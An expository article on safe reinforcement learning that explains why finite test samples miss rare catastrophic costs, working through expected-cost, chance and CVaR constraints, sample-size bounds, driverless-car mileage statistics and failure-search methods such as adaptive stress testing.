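# Estimating rare catastrophic costs from finite samples in safe reinforcement learning

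## Constrained reinforcement learning and its sampled cost estimates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program observes its situation, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it did. The policy is the rule that chooses the actions. An episode is one complete run of the policy, from a starting situation to the end of the run. Training adjusts the policy to earn as much reward per episode as possible, on average.

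A policy that earns a lot of reward can also do a lot of damage. Designers could subtract a penalty for damage from the reward, but they would have to choose its size. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, point out that such a weighted sum needs tuning and does not guarantee that the policy stays within a safety limit. Safe reinforcement learning mostly uses a separate number, the cost, to measure the harm done in an episode, and sets a budget, which is a limit on some summary of that cost. The cost might count a robot's collisions or the side effects of a course of treatment. The aim is to find the policy that earns the most reward while staying within budget.

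Developers check the budget by running the policy and recording the cost of each episode. This works well enough for common kinds of harm, but it may not work at all for a disaster that happens once in a hundred thousand episodes. The record probably won't include the disaster, and every figure computed from the record will then look fine.

### Cost as a constraint

The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state (which depends only on the current state and action), and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a budget d. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write the cost of an episode of T steps as a plain sum,

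C = c(0) + c(1) + … + c(T − 1),

and total reward R as the same sum over rewards. The standard problem is to choose a policy that will

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over all episodes, weighted by how often they occur.

Many papers discount later costs, but Lim and Yoo (2026) note in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* that many tasks set the limit on the undiscounted total. The undiscounted total seems better for catastrophes. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, drop discounting from their probability limits because future threats are often as important as the current one.

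The cost C is random because the same robot with the same policy meets different obstacles on different days. So "the cost is within budget" has no definite meaning until someone decides which feature of the distribution of C the limit applies to.

### Three kinds of limit

An *expected-cost constraint* limits the average:

E[C] ≤ d.

Constraining expected cost is the default in the field. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute its popularity to mathematical convenience, because cost then has the same form as reward and an algorithm can combine the two into a single objective, with an adjustable weight on cost that rises when the estimated cost is over budget. The constraint does not require any individual episode to stay within budget. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, consider a policy that incurs no cost in 95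 percent of episodes and a cost of L in the rest, which meets a budget of d whenever 0.05 × L ≤ d. With a budget of 5, one episode in twenty can have a cost of 100.

A *chance constraint* limits how often the cost passes a given level k:

P(C > k) ≤ δ.

A chance constraint suits events that either happen or do not, such as a walking robot falling over. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) observe in *Risk-Aware Robotics* that a probability is also an average. If an episode scores 1 when it ends in the defined catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the average score is the failure probability p. The chance constraint ignores severity, so an episode that costs slightly more than k counts the same as one that costs a million times k.

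*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, and a CVaR constraint limits that average:

CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, where CVaR_α(C) = min over z of { z + E[max(C − z, 0)] / α }.

The minimum is at the value at risk, the cost level that cuts off the worst fraction α. The second term adds the average amount by which costs in the tail exceed that level. Tetteh and Fleming illustrate how CVaR differs from the mean with a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within their budget of 25, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100.

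Rockafellar and Uryasev worked out the properties of CVaR for distributions in which single values have positive probability in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002). Both a finite batch of episodes and a catastrophe with one fixed cost give distributions of this kind. In the formula above, α is the tail fraction, so α = 0.01 selects the worst 1 percent, but Chow and colleagues use α for the confidence level, which would be 0.99 for the same tail.

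A CVaR constraint is stricter than the corresponding chance constraint. Akella and colleagues show that if CVaR is within the limit, at most a fraction α of episodes can exceed it, so the chance constraint also holds. Wachi and colleagues include an even stricter almost-sure constraint, which requires C ≤ d with probability 1. A batch of episodes can show that this constraint is violated, but not that it holds.

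### A warehouse robot

In an invented example, a robot carries goods around a warehouse. In an ordinary episode it scrapes a few boxes and sometimes brakes hard, and the cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 4, with a mean of 2. With probability p = 0.00001, or one episode in 100,000, it knocks a loaded rack into an occupied aisle, and that episode costs 1,000,000. The budget is 5 for both the expected cost and the CVaR over the worst 1 percent of episodes. The chance constraint allows a cost above 5 in at most 1 episode in 1,000.

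Somebody who knew the whole distribution could work out all three values exactly. The expected cost is

0.99999 × 2 + 0.00001 × 1,000,000 ≈ 12,

more than twice the budget. Ordinary episodes account for 2 of the 12 and the catastrophe for the other 10. The probability of a cost above 5 is just the failure probability, 0.00001, a hundred times smaller than the chance constraint allows. For the CVaR, the worst 1 percent of episodes contains every catastrophe, with probability 0.00001, and then the most expensive ordinary episodes, with probability 0.00999 and an average cost of about 3.98. That gives

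(0.00001 × 1,000,000 + 0.00999 × 3.98) / 0.01 ≈ 1,004,

some two hundred times the budget. All three values depend on p, and a person who knew p and the price of the catastrophe could reconstruct the rest from a few hours of ordinary driving.

The full cost distribution is unknown, so all three quantities have to be estimated from a finite number of episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an exact expected cost would need an average over infinitely many episodes, and its experiments average over a finite number of evaluation runs instead. From n episodes, the estimate of the expected cost is the sample mean, the estimate of P(C > k) is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds k, and the estimate of CVaR is the mean cost of the αn episodes with the highest costs. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*,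 use an equivalent formula for CVaR and warn that estimation gets harder further out in the tail because fewer observations contribute to it. Tetteh and Fleming, for instance, compute each CVaR figure from the worst ten of 100 episodes, and at α = 0.01 they would have only one episode to use.

Suppose the warehouse's engineers run 10,000 episodes and no rack comes down, which is what will happen about nine times in ten.

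| Limit | Requirement | True value | Estimate from a batch with no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | at most 5 | about 12 (fails) | about 2 (passes) |
| Chance of a cost above 5 | at most 0.001 | 0.00001 (passes) | 0 (passes) |
| CVaR of the worst 1 percent | at most 5 | about 1,004 (fails) | about 3.98 (passes) |

The robot passes every check. CVaR, which people use to control tail risk, does no better than the mean here, since the worst 1 percent of this batch is a hundred ordinary episodes with slightly more scraping than usual.

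The batch also contains no warning. The engineers would normally report a standard error with their mean, and the one calculated from these 10,000 costs is about 0.01. The true standard deviation of C is about 3,160, nearly all of it due to the catastrophe, so the true standard error is about 32. If exactly one rack comes down in the 10,000 episodes, the estimates are too high instead, with a mean of about 102 and a CVaR of about 10,004. The sample mean is unbiased, so it averages 12 over all possible batches, but no single batch of this size gives a mean near 12.

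Some error bounds allow for costs that are not in the batch. The bound that Lim and Yoo apply to their cost estimates includes a term proportional to the largest value a single sample could take, so a possible cost of 1,000,000 widens the margin even if it has never occurred. But the engineers have to supply that largest value, and if they took it from the batch, they would use 4 instead of 1,000,000.

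### Wrong limits and unmeasured limits

This example involves two different failures, which the literature tends to describe in the same words. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that constraints on the expectation "overlook" rare, high-impact events. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *SteinGate* that a bound on expected cumulative cost often fails to detect them. Both criticisms fairly describe what happens in practice. Taken literally, though, they do not fit the warehouse, where the catastrophe makes up five sixths of the true expected cost and is missing only from the sample.

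A limit is *wrong* when a policy can satisfy it, with its true value known exactly, and still be unacceptable. The chance constraint in the warehouse is an example, assuming that the owners care about the rack. The robot keeps its costs at or below 5 in all but 1 episode in 100,000, and it would still pass if the catastrophe cost a billion. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, make this objection with two controllers. The mild one costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The disastrous one costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. The value at risk for the worst 30 percent is 2 for the mild controller and 1.99 for the disastrous one, so a designer who ranks controllers by value at risk, which is in effect a chance constraint, picks the disastrous one, while a designer who ranks them by CVaR picks the mild one.

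An expected-cost constraint can also fail to limit rare, large costs. If the falling rack cost 200,000 instead of 1,000,000, the robot's true expected cost would be about 4, within its budget, but the CVaR over its worst 1 percent of outcomes would be about 204.

Trained policies show the same gap between mean and tail. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a common benchmark, with a cost budget of 25. The worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on the mean, so checking the mean would have detected this. On one task, however, constrained policy optimization had a mean cost of 19, within budget, while its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. A hundred episodes were enough to reveal this because the tail made up a tenth of all episodes, so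 the remedy in this case is to change the limit.

A limit is *unmeasured* when the policy violates it but the available estimate does not show the violation. The limits on the warehouse robot's expected cost and CVaR are both unmeasured. Changing the limit does not help, and the usual fix for a wrong limit produces an unmeasured one. If the owners tighten the chance constraint from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, the robot violates it by a factor of ten, but the batch estimate is still 0. If they switch from expected cost to CVaR in the case with the cheaper rack, the true value is about 204, but the batch estimate is still 3.98.

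Even a cost budget of zero gives no protection if the unsafe event is missing from the data used to learn the cost model. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small counterexample in which a safe action has no reward and no cost, and an unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. A model trained on such data predicts zero cost for both actions, so the unsafe action looks better no matter how heavily the training objective weights cost.

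A better statistic cannot make up for the absence of catastrophes in a batch. Consider a second warehouse robot that is identical to the first except that it never brings down a rack. Among batches without a catastrophe, the two robots' costs follow exactly the same distribution, so any test that uses only those costs will pass both robots equally often. This applies to tests based on the sample mean or CVaR, and to the check in SteinGate, which compares observed costs with a safe reference distribution. To tell the robots apart, the engineers need more episodes, episodes chosen differently, or information about an episode beyond its final cost.

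## How many test episodes a cost limit requires

The simplest remedy is to run more episodes. For a catastrophe that either happens or does not, a short calculation gives the number needed, which depends heavily on the limit. For the warehouse robot, 3,000 episodes without a catastrophe are enough to establish the chance constraint, while the limit on CVaR requires about 300 million.

### A clean record

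Suppose that the engineers run n episodes of a fixed policy, that the episodes are independent of each other, and that situations come up in testing as often as they do in use. If each episode ends in catastrophe with probability p, all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls quickly as p grows, so a long clean record is evidence against a large p. The usual cut-off is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

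(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

With 95 percent confidence, then, p is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95 percent describes the method: whatever the true p is, the bound comes out too low in at most 5 percent of batches. (To say how probable it is that p lies below 3/n, one also needs a prior belief about p, as in a Bayesian analysis.)

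After 10,000 clean episodes, the bound is 0.0003, thirty times the robot's true failure probability. At a cost of 1,000,000 per catastrophe, a failure probability of 0.0003 would add 300 to the expected cost, so a batch with a mean cost of 2 is compatible with a true mean of about 302.

The rule also works backwards. To show that p is no greater than some value, the engineers need 3 divided by that value in clean episodes. Each of the three limits allows a different p:

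| Limit | Largest p that meets it | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cost above 5, at most 0.001 | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| Expected cost, at most 5 | 0.000003 | 1,000,000 |
| CVaR of the worst 1 percent, at most 5 | about 0.00000001 | about 300,000,000 |

Ordinary episodes account for 2 of the 5 units of expected cost, so catastrophes may add at most 3. At 1,000,000 units each, that allows three catastrophes per million episodes. For CVaR, ordinary scrapes account for about 4 of the 5 units, leaving about 1 for catastrophes. CVaR also divides by α = 0.01, which multiplies each catastrophe's contribution by 100. Running one episode a minute continuously, it takes two days to verify the chance constraint, nearly two years to verify the expected cost, and about 570 years to verify the CVaR.

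So the 10,000 clean episodes did establish that the robot meets the chance constraint, but it can meet that constraint and still be unacceptable.

A million-episode test would almost certainly catch the warehouse robot, which has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finishing without a catastrophe. But a good robot with p = 0.000001, whose expected cost of 3 is well within budget, would finish without one only 37 percent of the time. Engineers can make the test fairer by allowing a few catastrophes and running it for longer. After four catastrophes in n episodes, the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 9.15/n, so passing a test of 3.05 million episodes that allows up to four establishes the same limit, and the good robot passes about 81 percent of the time. Engineers have to fix the length and the number of catastrophes allowed in advance, because the 5 percent error rate no longer holds if they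 keep adding episodes until the record looks good enough.

The conditions behind the rule are easy to break. If the engineers retrain the policy halfway through, the first half of the episodes tested a different policy. If all 10,000 episodes take place in one building with an unusually level floor, they are closer to one trial of how the policy handles floors than to 10,000 separate trials.

### Measuring the failure probability

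A clean record gives only a ceiling on p. To estimate p itself, plain sampling divides the number of failures by the number of episodes. Each episode scores 1 or 0, with variance p(1 − p), so the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

The expected number of failures in the batch is np, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how many failures the engineers observe. A relative standard error of 10 percent takes about 100 failures, which means 100/p episodes, or 10 million for the warehouse. An estimate that falls within 10 percent of the truth 95 percent of the time takes about 384/p episodes.

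In a batch of 10,000 episodes, np is 0.1 and the relative error is about 316 percent. The mean cost of such a batch is about 2 if it contains no catastrophe and at least 102 if it contains any. It can't be near the true value of 12, because that would require a tenth of a catastrophe. A batch of 100,000 can give the right answer, since a single catastrophe makes its mean 12, but only 37 percent of batches that size contain exactly one, and another 37 percent contain none.

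The absolute error is small by comparison, since an estimate of 0 is off by only 0.00001, but it becomes significant when multiplied by the price of the rack.

### Costs without a known maximum

These counts for expected cost depend on the figure of 1,000,000. For a clean batch in a system whose cost cannot exceed M, the bound on the expected cost is roughly the average ordinary cost plus 3M/n. The number of episodes required therefore grows in proportion to M, and if the engineers do not know M, they have no bound.

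Suppose a robot has completed a million test episodes without a catastrophe, but it could start a fire with a probability of 1 in 100 million per episode and a cost of 100 billion. The fire would add 1,000 to the expected cost per episode, yet the test would have had only about a 1 percent chance of including one. A longer test does not solve this problem, because for any number of episodes, an event can be rare enough to be missing from the record and costly enough to dominate the mean.

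R. R. Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved this in *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (1956). If the only restriction on a distribution is that its mean is finite, no test of a hypothesis about the mean can reject a false hypothesis more often than it is allowed to reject a true one, and no valid confidence interval for the mean is always bounded. For upper bounds on cost, the proof mixes a second distribution into any cost distribution with a tiny probability ε. However small ε is, the mixture's mean can be made arbitrarily large by giving the second distribution a large enough mean. A batch of n episodes from the mixture contains nothing from the second distribution with probability (1 − ε)^n, which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. A method that uses only the batch therefore gives almost the same answers for the original and the mixture, but its bound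 must cover the mixture's mean 95 percent of the time. Since that mean can be arbitrarily large, the method has to return an infinite bound at least 95 percent of the time, even for a robot whose cost never exceeds 4.

Because costs are never negative, finite samples can still give useful lower bounds on expected cost, and so can show that a policy is over budget. Showing that it is within budget requires outside information, such as a physical limit on the damage, a legal cap on liability, or a decision to count every cost above M as M, in which case the guarantee covers only the capped cost. A known limit on the variance would also be enough, though the variance of the warehouse costs comes almost entirely from the same unseen event.

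For some measures of risk, even a known maximum is not enough. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, examine a family of measures that includes the mean, CVaR and the worst possible outcome. For a random reward X, each member has the form

max over η of { η + E[u(X − η)] },

where u is a utility function that can penalise shortfalls below the chosen level η. CVaR comes from a u that multiplies shortfalls by 1/α and ignores gains. The worst-case measure comes from a u that makes every shortfall infinitely bad. Mortensen and Talebi prove that, apart from the plain mean, a finite number of samples is enough for a guarantee over all problems of a given size exactly when u is finite everywhere.

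Their counterexample has a single action, which leads to a good state or, with probability q, to a bad one. The worst case is good if q is 0 and bad if q is positive, however small. To be right in both cases with 95 percent probability, a learner needs at least about 2.3/q samples, which is 230,000 when q is 0.00001 and grows without limit as q approaches 0. All rewards in this example are bounded, so the unlimited sample requirement comes from the infinite weight on the bad state.

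### Margins for sampled CVaR

CVaR at a fixed α gives the tail a finite weight of 1/α, so sampled estimates of it do come with error bounds, provided that costs lie between 0 and a known M. One bound follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, for δ up to one half, the true chance of exceeding any cost level is at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) above the share of sampled episodes that exceed it, at all levels at once. Averaging over the worst fraction α then gives

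CVaR_α(C) ≤ sampled CVaR + (M/α) × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

David Brown published a bound in 2007 that deteriorates more slowly as α shrinks. Its margin is

M × √(5 ln(3/δ) / (αn)).

Here αn is the number of episodes in the sampled tail, so the margin resembles the one for an ordinary mean over αn episodes. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) point out in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* that Brown's bound requires a continuous distribution. A catastrophe that always has the same cost violates that condition.

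For the warehouse's 10,000 episodes, with α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the general margin is about 1.2 million, which is more than the largest possible cost. Brown's would be about 450,000 if it applied. Both margins allow for any distribution of costs up to M, and neither makes use of the fact that no cost in the batch was above 4. The rule of three does use it. If costs above 4 have probability at most 3/n, and 3/n is below α, then

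CVaR_α(C) ≤ 4 + 3M/(αn).

This gives about 30,000 for the same batch. The margin in Wang and colleagues' algorithm has a similar component. For a single policy and costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the margin is √(2 ln(1/δ)/(αn)) + ln(1/δ)/(αn). With δ = 0.05, the last term is about 3/(αn), which is the rule-of-three bound, 3/n, divided by the tail fraction α.

Applied to one clean batch of 10,000 episodes, the rule-of-three bound deteriorates quickly as α shrinks, while the sampled CVaR hardly moves:

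| α | Episodes in the sampled tail | Sampled CVaR | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 3.80 | 3,004 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3.98 | 30,004 |
| 0.001 | 10 | about 4 | 300,004 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | about 4 | 1,000,000 |

In the last row, α is smaller than 3/n, so the whole tail could consist of catastrophes, and the only bound is the maximum cost the engineers supplied. An owner who reduces α to be more careful about disasters therefore makes the limit stricter but also weakens the test of whether the system meets it.

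### Learning instead of testing

So far the policy has been fixed. A learning program has to compare many policies, most of which it has hardly tried, and several papers prove lower bounds on how much experience this takes. Such a bound means that every algorithm needs at least that much experience on some problem, though particular problems may be much easier.

Wang and colleagues start with a program that chooses among A actions in each of K rounds. Its regret is the total shortfall between the CVaR of the best action and the CVaR of the actions it chose. (These papers measure rewards instead of costs, so the worst outcomes are the lowest.) Their hard case has two nearly identical actions that each give a reward of 0 or 1. The riskier action gives 0 with probability α, and the safer one gives 0 with probability α − ε. The worst fraction α of the riskier action's outcomes is all zeros, so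 its CVaR is 0. The same fraction of the safer action's outcomes includes some ones, so its CVaR is ε/α. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the CVaRs are 0 and 0.1, although the failure rates are 1 percent and 0.9 percent. Telling such rates apart takes on the order of α/ε² trials, here about 10,000. In terms of the difference in CVaR, Δ = ε/α, this is 1/(αΔ²), whereas detecting a difference of Δ in the mean takes on the order of 1/Δ² trials.

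From this pair they derive an expected regret of at least

(1/(24e)) × √((A − 1)K/α),

and a version for reinforcement learning replaces A − 1 with S(A − 1), where S is the number of states. Compared with learning the mean, the regret is larger by a factor of 1/√α and the number of episodes by 1/α, so a program that cares about the worst 1 percent needs about a hundred times as many. The result assumes finitely many states and actions, a tail fraction below one half, a minimum number of episodes, and total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The scaling conceals a lot when catastrophes are expensive. In the warehouse, a cost difference of 1 becomes 0.000001, and 1/(αΔ²) becomes 10^14. This is the count for the hardest problems, in which failures are about as common as α. The warehouse's catastrophes are far rarer than that, which is why 300 million clean episodes would be enough to verify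 its CVaR.

CVaR can also be applied at every step. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, studied learning with this *iterated CVaR*, in which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the CVaR of the next state's value. The program plans for a bad outcome at every step, so it avoids catastrophic states more strictly than one that uses only the CVaR of the total reward.

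Deng, Khan and Zou (2025) give a lower bound for this objective in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*. They assume finitely many states and actions, discounted rewards, and a simulator that can start from any state and action on request. To come within ε of the best policy, a learner needs at least, up to logarithmic factors,

(1 − γα) × SA / (α(1 − γ)⁴ε²)

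samples, where γ is the discount factor and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter.

The formula grows without limit as α goes to 0, but the number of samples needed levels off in any fixed problem. Let p_min be the smallest nonzero probability of moving from any state and action to any next state. When α is at most p_min, the CVaR of the next value is the worst next value, so the learner only has to see every possible next state at least once. Deng and colleagues show upper and lower bounds of SA/p_min samples for this case, up to logarithmic factors. This is the rule of three in reverse, since an outcome with probability p_min has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 3/p_min draws.

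p_min is the probability of a single step from a known state, so it can be much larger than the probability that an episode fails. For example, a disaster that happens in 1 episode in 100,000 might require a situation that arises in 1 episode in 1,000, followed by a mishap with a probability of 1 in 100. A simulator that can start in the dangerous situation needs about 300 draws to find the mishap, while one that must start every episode from the beginning needs about 300,000. Du and colleagues analyse a learner that always begins in the same state. When α is small, their regret bound grows with one over the square root of the smallest probability of reaching any reachable state, and the same factor appears in their lower bound. They also leave open how a learner that considers only the worst path could tell when to stop and declare a policy optimal, because they could not construct confidence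 intervals for a minimum. The bound of Deng and colleagues does not remove the difficulty in practice, because calculating how many samples are enough requires knowing p_min.

Mortensen and Talebi, who also assume a finite problem with discounting and a simulator, improve the lower bound for iterated CVaR when α is small. Theirs grows as

SA / ((1 − γ)²α²ε²),

again up to logarithmic factors and for small enough ε. The growth with 1/α² matches the best known upper bound. At α = 0.01 it means a factor of 10,000, compared with 100 for CVaR of the total reward, so the stricter objective is also much more expensive to learn. Neither of the two lower bounds for iterated CVaR is always the better one. Ignoring constants, Mortensen and Talebi's is larger when α is below about (1 − γ)², and that of Deng and colleagues is larger when many steps matter.

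### Driving miles

The best-known application of these calculations is to driverless cars, with miles in place of episodes. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, uses the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

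The shorter distance now looks achievable. Waymo, the robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95 percent reduction, which implies about 3 such crashes instead of about 58. Three crashes in that many miles give a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.03 per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21, so chance does not plausibly explain the gap. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes in its separate analysis of about 50 million driverless miles. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers'.

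Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to show a lower death rate than human drivers. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo's upper bound would be about 1.10, just above the human rate. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to bring the bound down to that rate. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths, and it does not report them as a separate category. Inferring fewer deaths from fewer serious injuries requires assuming that the ratio of deaths to serious injuries is about the same for robotaxis as for human drivers.

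The national death rate is also a poor benchmark. It covers every kind of road, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and analysts object that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The result also depends on which deaths are counted. CBS News reported in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's statistics include crashes regardless of fault, and Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* describes many in which another vehicle ran into the robotaxi. Deaths are so rare that counting or excluding a single one can change the result of the test.

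Waymo's 271.3 million miles also come from more than one policy. The company pools all its software and hardware releases because splitting the record would leave too few miles for each. The pooled figure fairly summarizes the service's record so far, but it is weaker evidence about the latest release.

Waymo's fleet added roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace it would need more than forty years to reach 8.8 billion miles. If its death rate is a tenth of the human rate, measuring it to within 20 percent would take 88 billion miles, because the fleet would have to drive ten times as far to record the required 96 deaths.

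## Searching for failures before measuring their rate

Plain sampling uses almost every episode on situations that the policy handles well. A failure search can avoid most of those episodes by using optimisation to look for situations in which the policy fails, regardless of how often they come up in use. In a good case, it finds a failure within a few dozen episodes when plain sampling would need a hundred thousand, but it does not measure how common that failure is. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability that a failure will occur.

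### What a search controls and what it optimises

A search usually runs in a simulator. It may choose the starting situation, such as the height of the warehouse robot's load. It may add disturbances during the episode, such as sensor errors or a slippery patch of floor. It may also control other agents, such as a worker who steps out from behind a shelf. The policy stays fixed, and the search requires only observations of its behavior.

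A search with unlimited control would nearly always find a failure, because it could make a simulated worker push the rack over. Most searches therefore draw on situations that occur in use, or penalise unlikely disturbances.

The search also needs a quantity to optimise. If we record only whether a rack fell, nearly every episode scores 0, and we can't tell which came closest to catastrophe. A *severity score* is a graded measure of how close an episode came, such as the furthest that any rack tilted. The search can then change a situation slightly, check whether the rack tilts further, and continue in that direction if it does.

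Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, ran searches with and without a severity score. In their simulation, a car approaches a crosswalk, and the search controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's perception of the pedestrian. When the score included the distance between car and pedestrian, all three of their algorithms quickly found collisions. They then removed the distance from the score and moved the pedestrian's starting point from 4 to 6 metres away, and a search based on deep reinforcement learning found no collisions in 100 rounds of training. When they also doubled the number of steps per episode, a tree search that had worked until then found none either. Only go-explore, which returns to points it has already reached and explores from there, kept finding collisions. The experiment does not isolate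 the effect of the score, because the starting point also changed, and from the closer one even average behaviour led to a collision.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing treats the search itself as a reinforcement learning problem. The learner is an adversary whose actions are the disturbances, and the policy under test is part of the adversary's environment. In the version that Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the adversary observes the state s of the simulation at each step and chooses a disturbance x. The simulator works out the policy's response and moves to the next state. The adversary's reward has three parts:

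- log p(x | s) at each step before the end, where p(x | s) says how likely that disturbance is in ordinary use
- a fixed bonus if the episode ends in failure
- −d if the episode ends without a failure, where d is a miss distance, such as the smallest gap between two aircraft.

The logarithms make the adversary look for likely failures. If three disturbances have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the sequence has a probability of 0.01, and their logarithms add up to log 0.01, so maximising the sum maximises the sequence's probability. If the bonus is large enough, any failure gets more reward than any safe episode, so the adversary first learns to cause a failure, then looks for a more likely one. If the simulator hides its state, the adversary can choose seeds for the random-number generator instead, and return to an earlier point by replaying the same seeds.

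Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. It found near-collisions in 18 of 100 starting encounters between two aircraft, while plain sampling with the same computing time found none. With three aircraft, the adversary found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, the system instructed all three aircraft to climb at the same rate because of a rare fault in the way it coordinates aircraft in pairs.

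The 18 percent is the share of starting encounters from which the adversary managed to steer two aircraft together, not the probability of failure. In about 6 million encounters simulated from the same model of air traffic, a later prototype had a near-collision about once in 5,700 encounters.

A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and rewards the adversary when only one of them fails. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and found 28 near-collisions that occurred under ACAS X but not under its predecessor, and 39 that occurred only under the predecessor. After retraining their policy, the warehouse engineers could use the same variant to look for accidents that the old policy would have avoided.

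According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), the main weakness of such searches is that they tend to converge on a single failure. One example may be enough to diagnose a fault, but the failure probability p covers every way the system can fail.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps, as many image generators do. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) trains one to generate many different sequences of disturbances that lead to failure.

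The method begins with a batch of ordinary simulated episodes, each with a severity score, and the model learns which disturbances go with which scores. The search then sets a threshold that separates, say, the worst half of the episodes from the rest. The model generates disturbances meant to score between the threshold and outright failure, the search simulates them to get their true scores, and the threshold moves to the median score of the new batch. The model trains again on the most dangerous sequences collected so far, and these steps repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

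To measure how much of the true range of failures the method covers, Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 real failures for each of five test problems by plain sampling. For a simulated lunar lander, which missed its landing pad about once in 1.8 million attempts, this took 2 billion simulations, or 520 days on one processor core. Each search was then limited to 100,000 simulations, in which plain sampling would find about 0.06 lander failures on average.

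After training, 91 percent of the lander episodes from adaptive stress testing ended in failure, compared with 67 percent of those from the diffusion model. But the failures from adaptive stress testing were nearly all alike, and only 3 percent of the real failures had one of them close by, while 88 percent had one from the diffusion model. For an F-16 autopilot that is supposed to avoid hitting the ground, these shares were 0.2 percent and 98 percent.

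### Learning from weaker agents

Both methods work best with a severity score, and diffusion-based sampling requires one. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), the founding study of failure search for learned agents, used only a yes-or-no signal. Because the agent rarely failed, the DeepMind team learned from earlier versions of it, which failed more often.

The experiments used two simulated tasks. In the driving task, the starting situation is the shape of a race track, and a failure is any collision with a wall. In the humanoid task, the starting situation is the initial pose of a body with 21 degrees of freedom, and a failure is a fall. The search chooses only the starting situation x. Everything else that varies in the episode remains random, so each situation has its own probability of failure, f(x).

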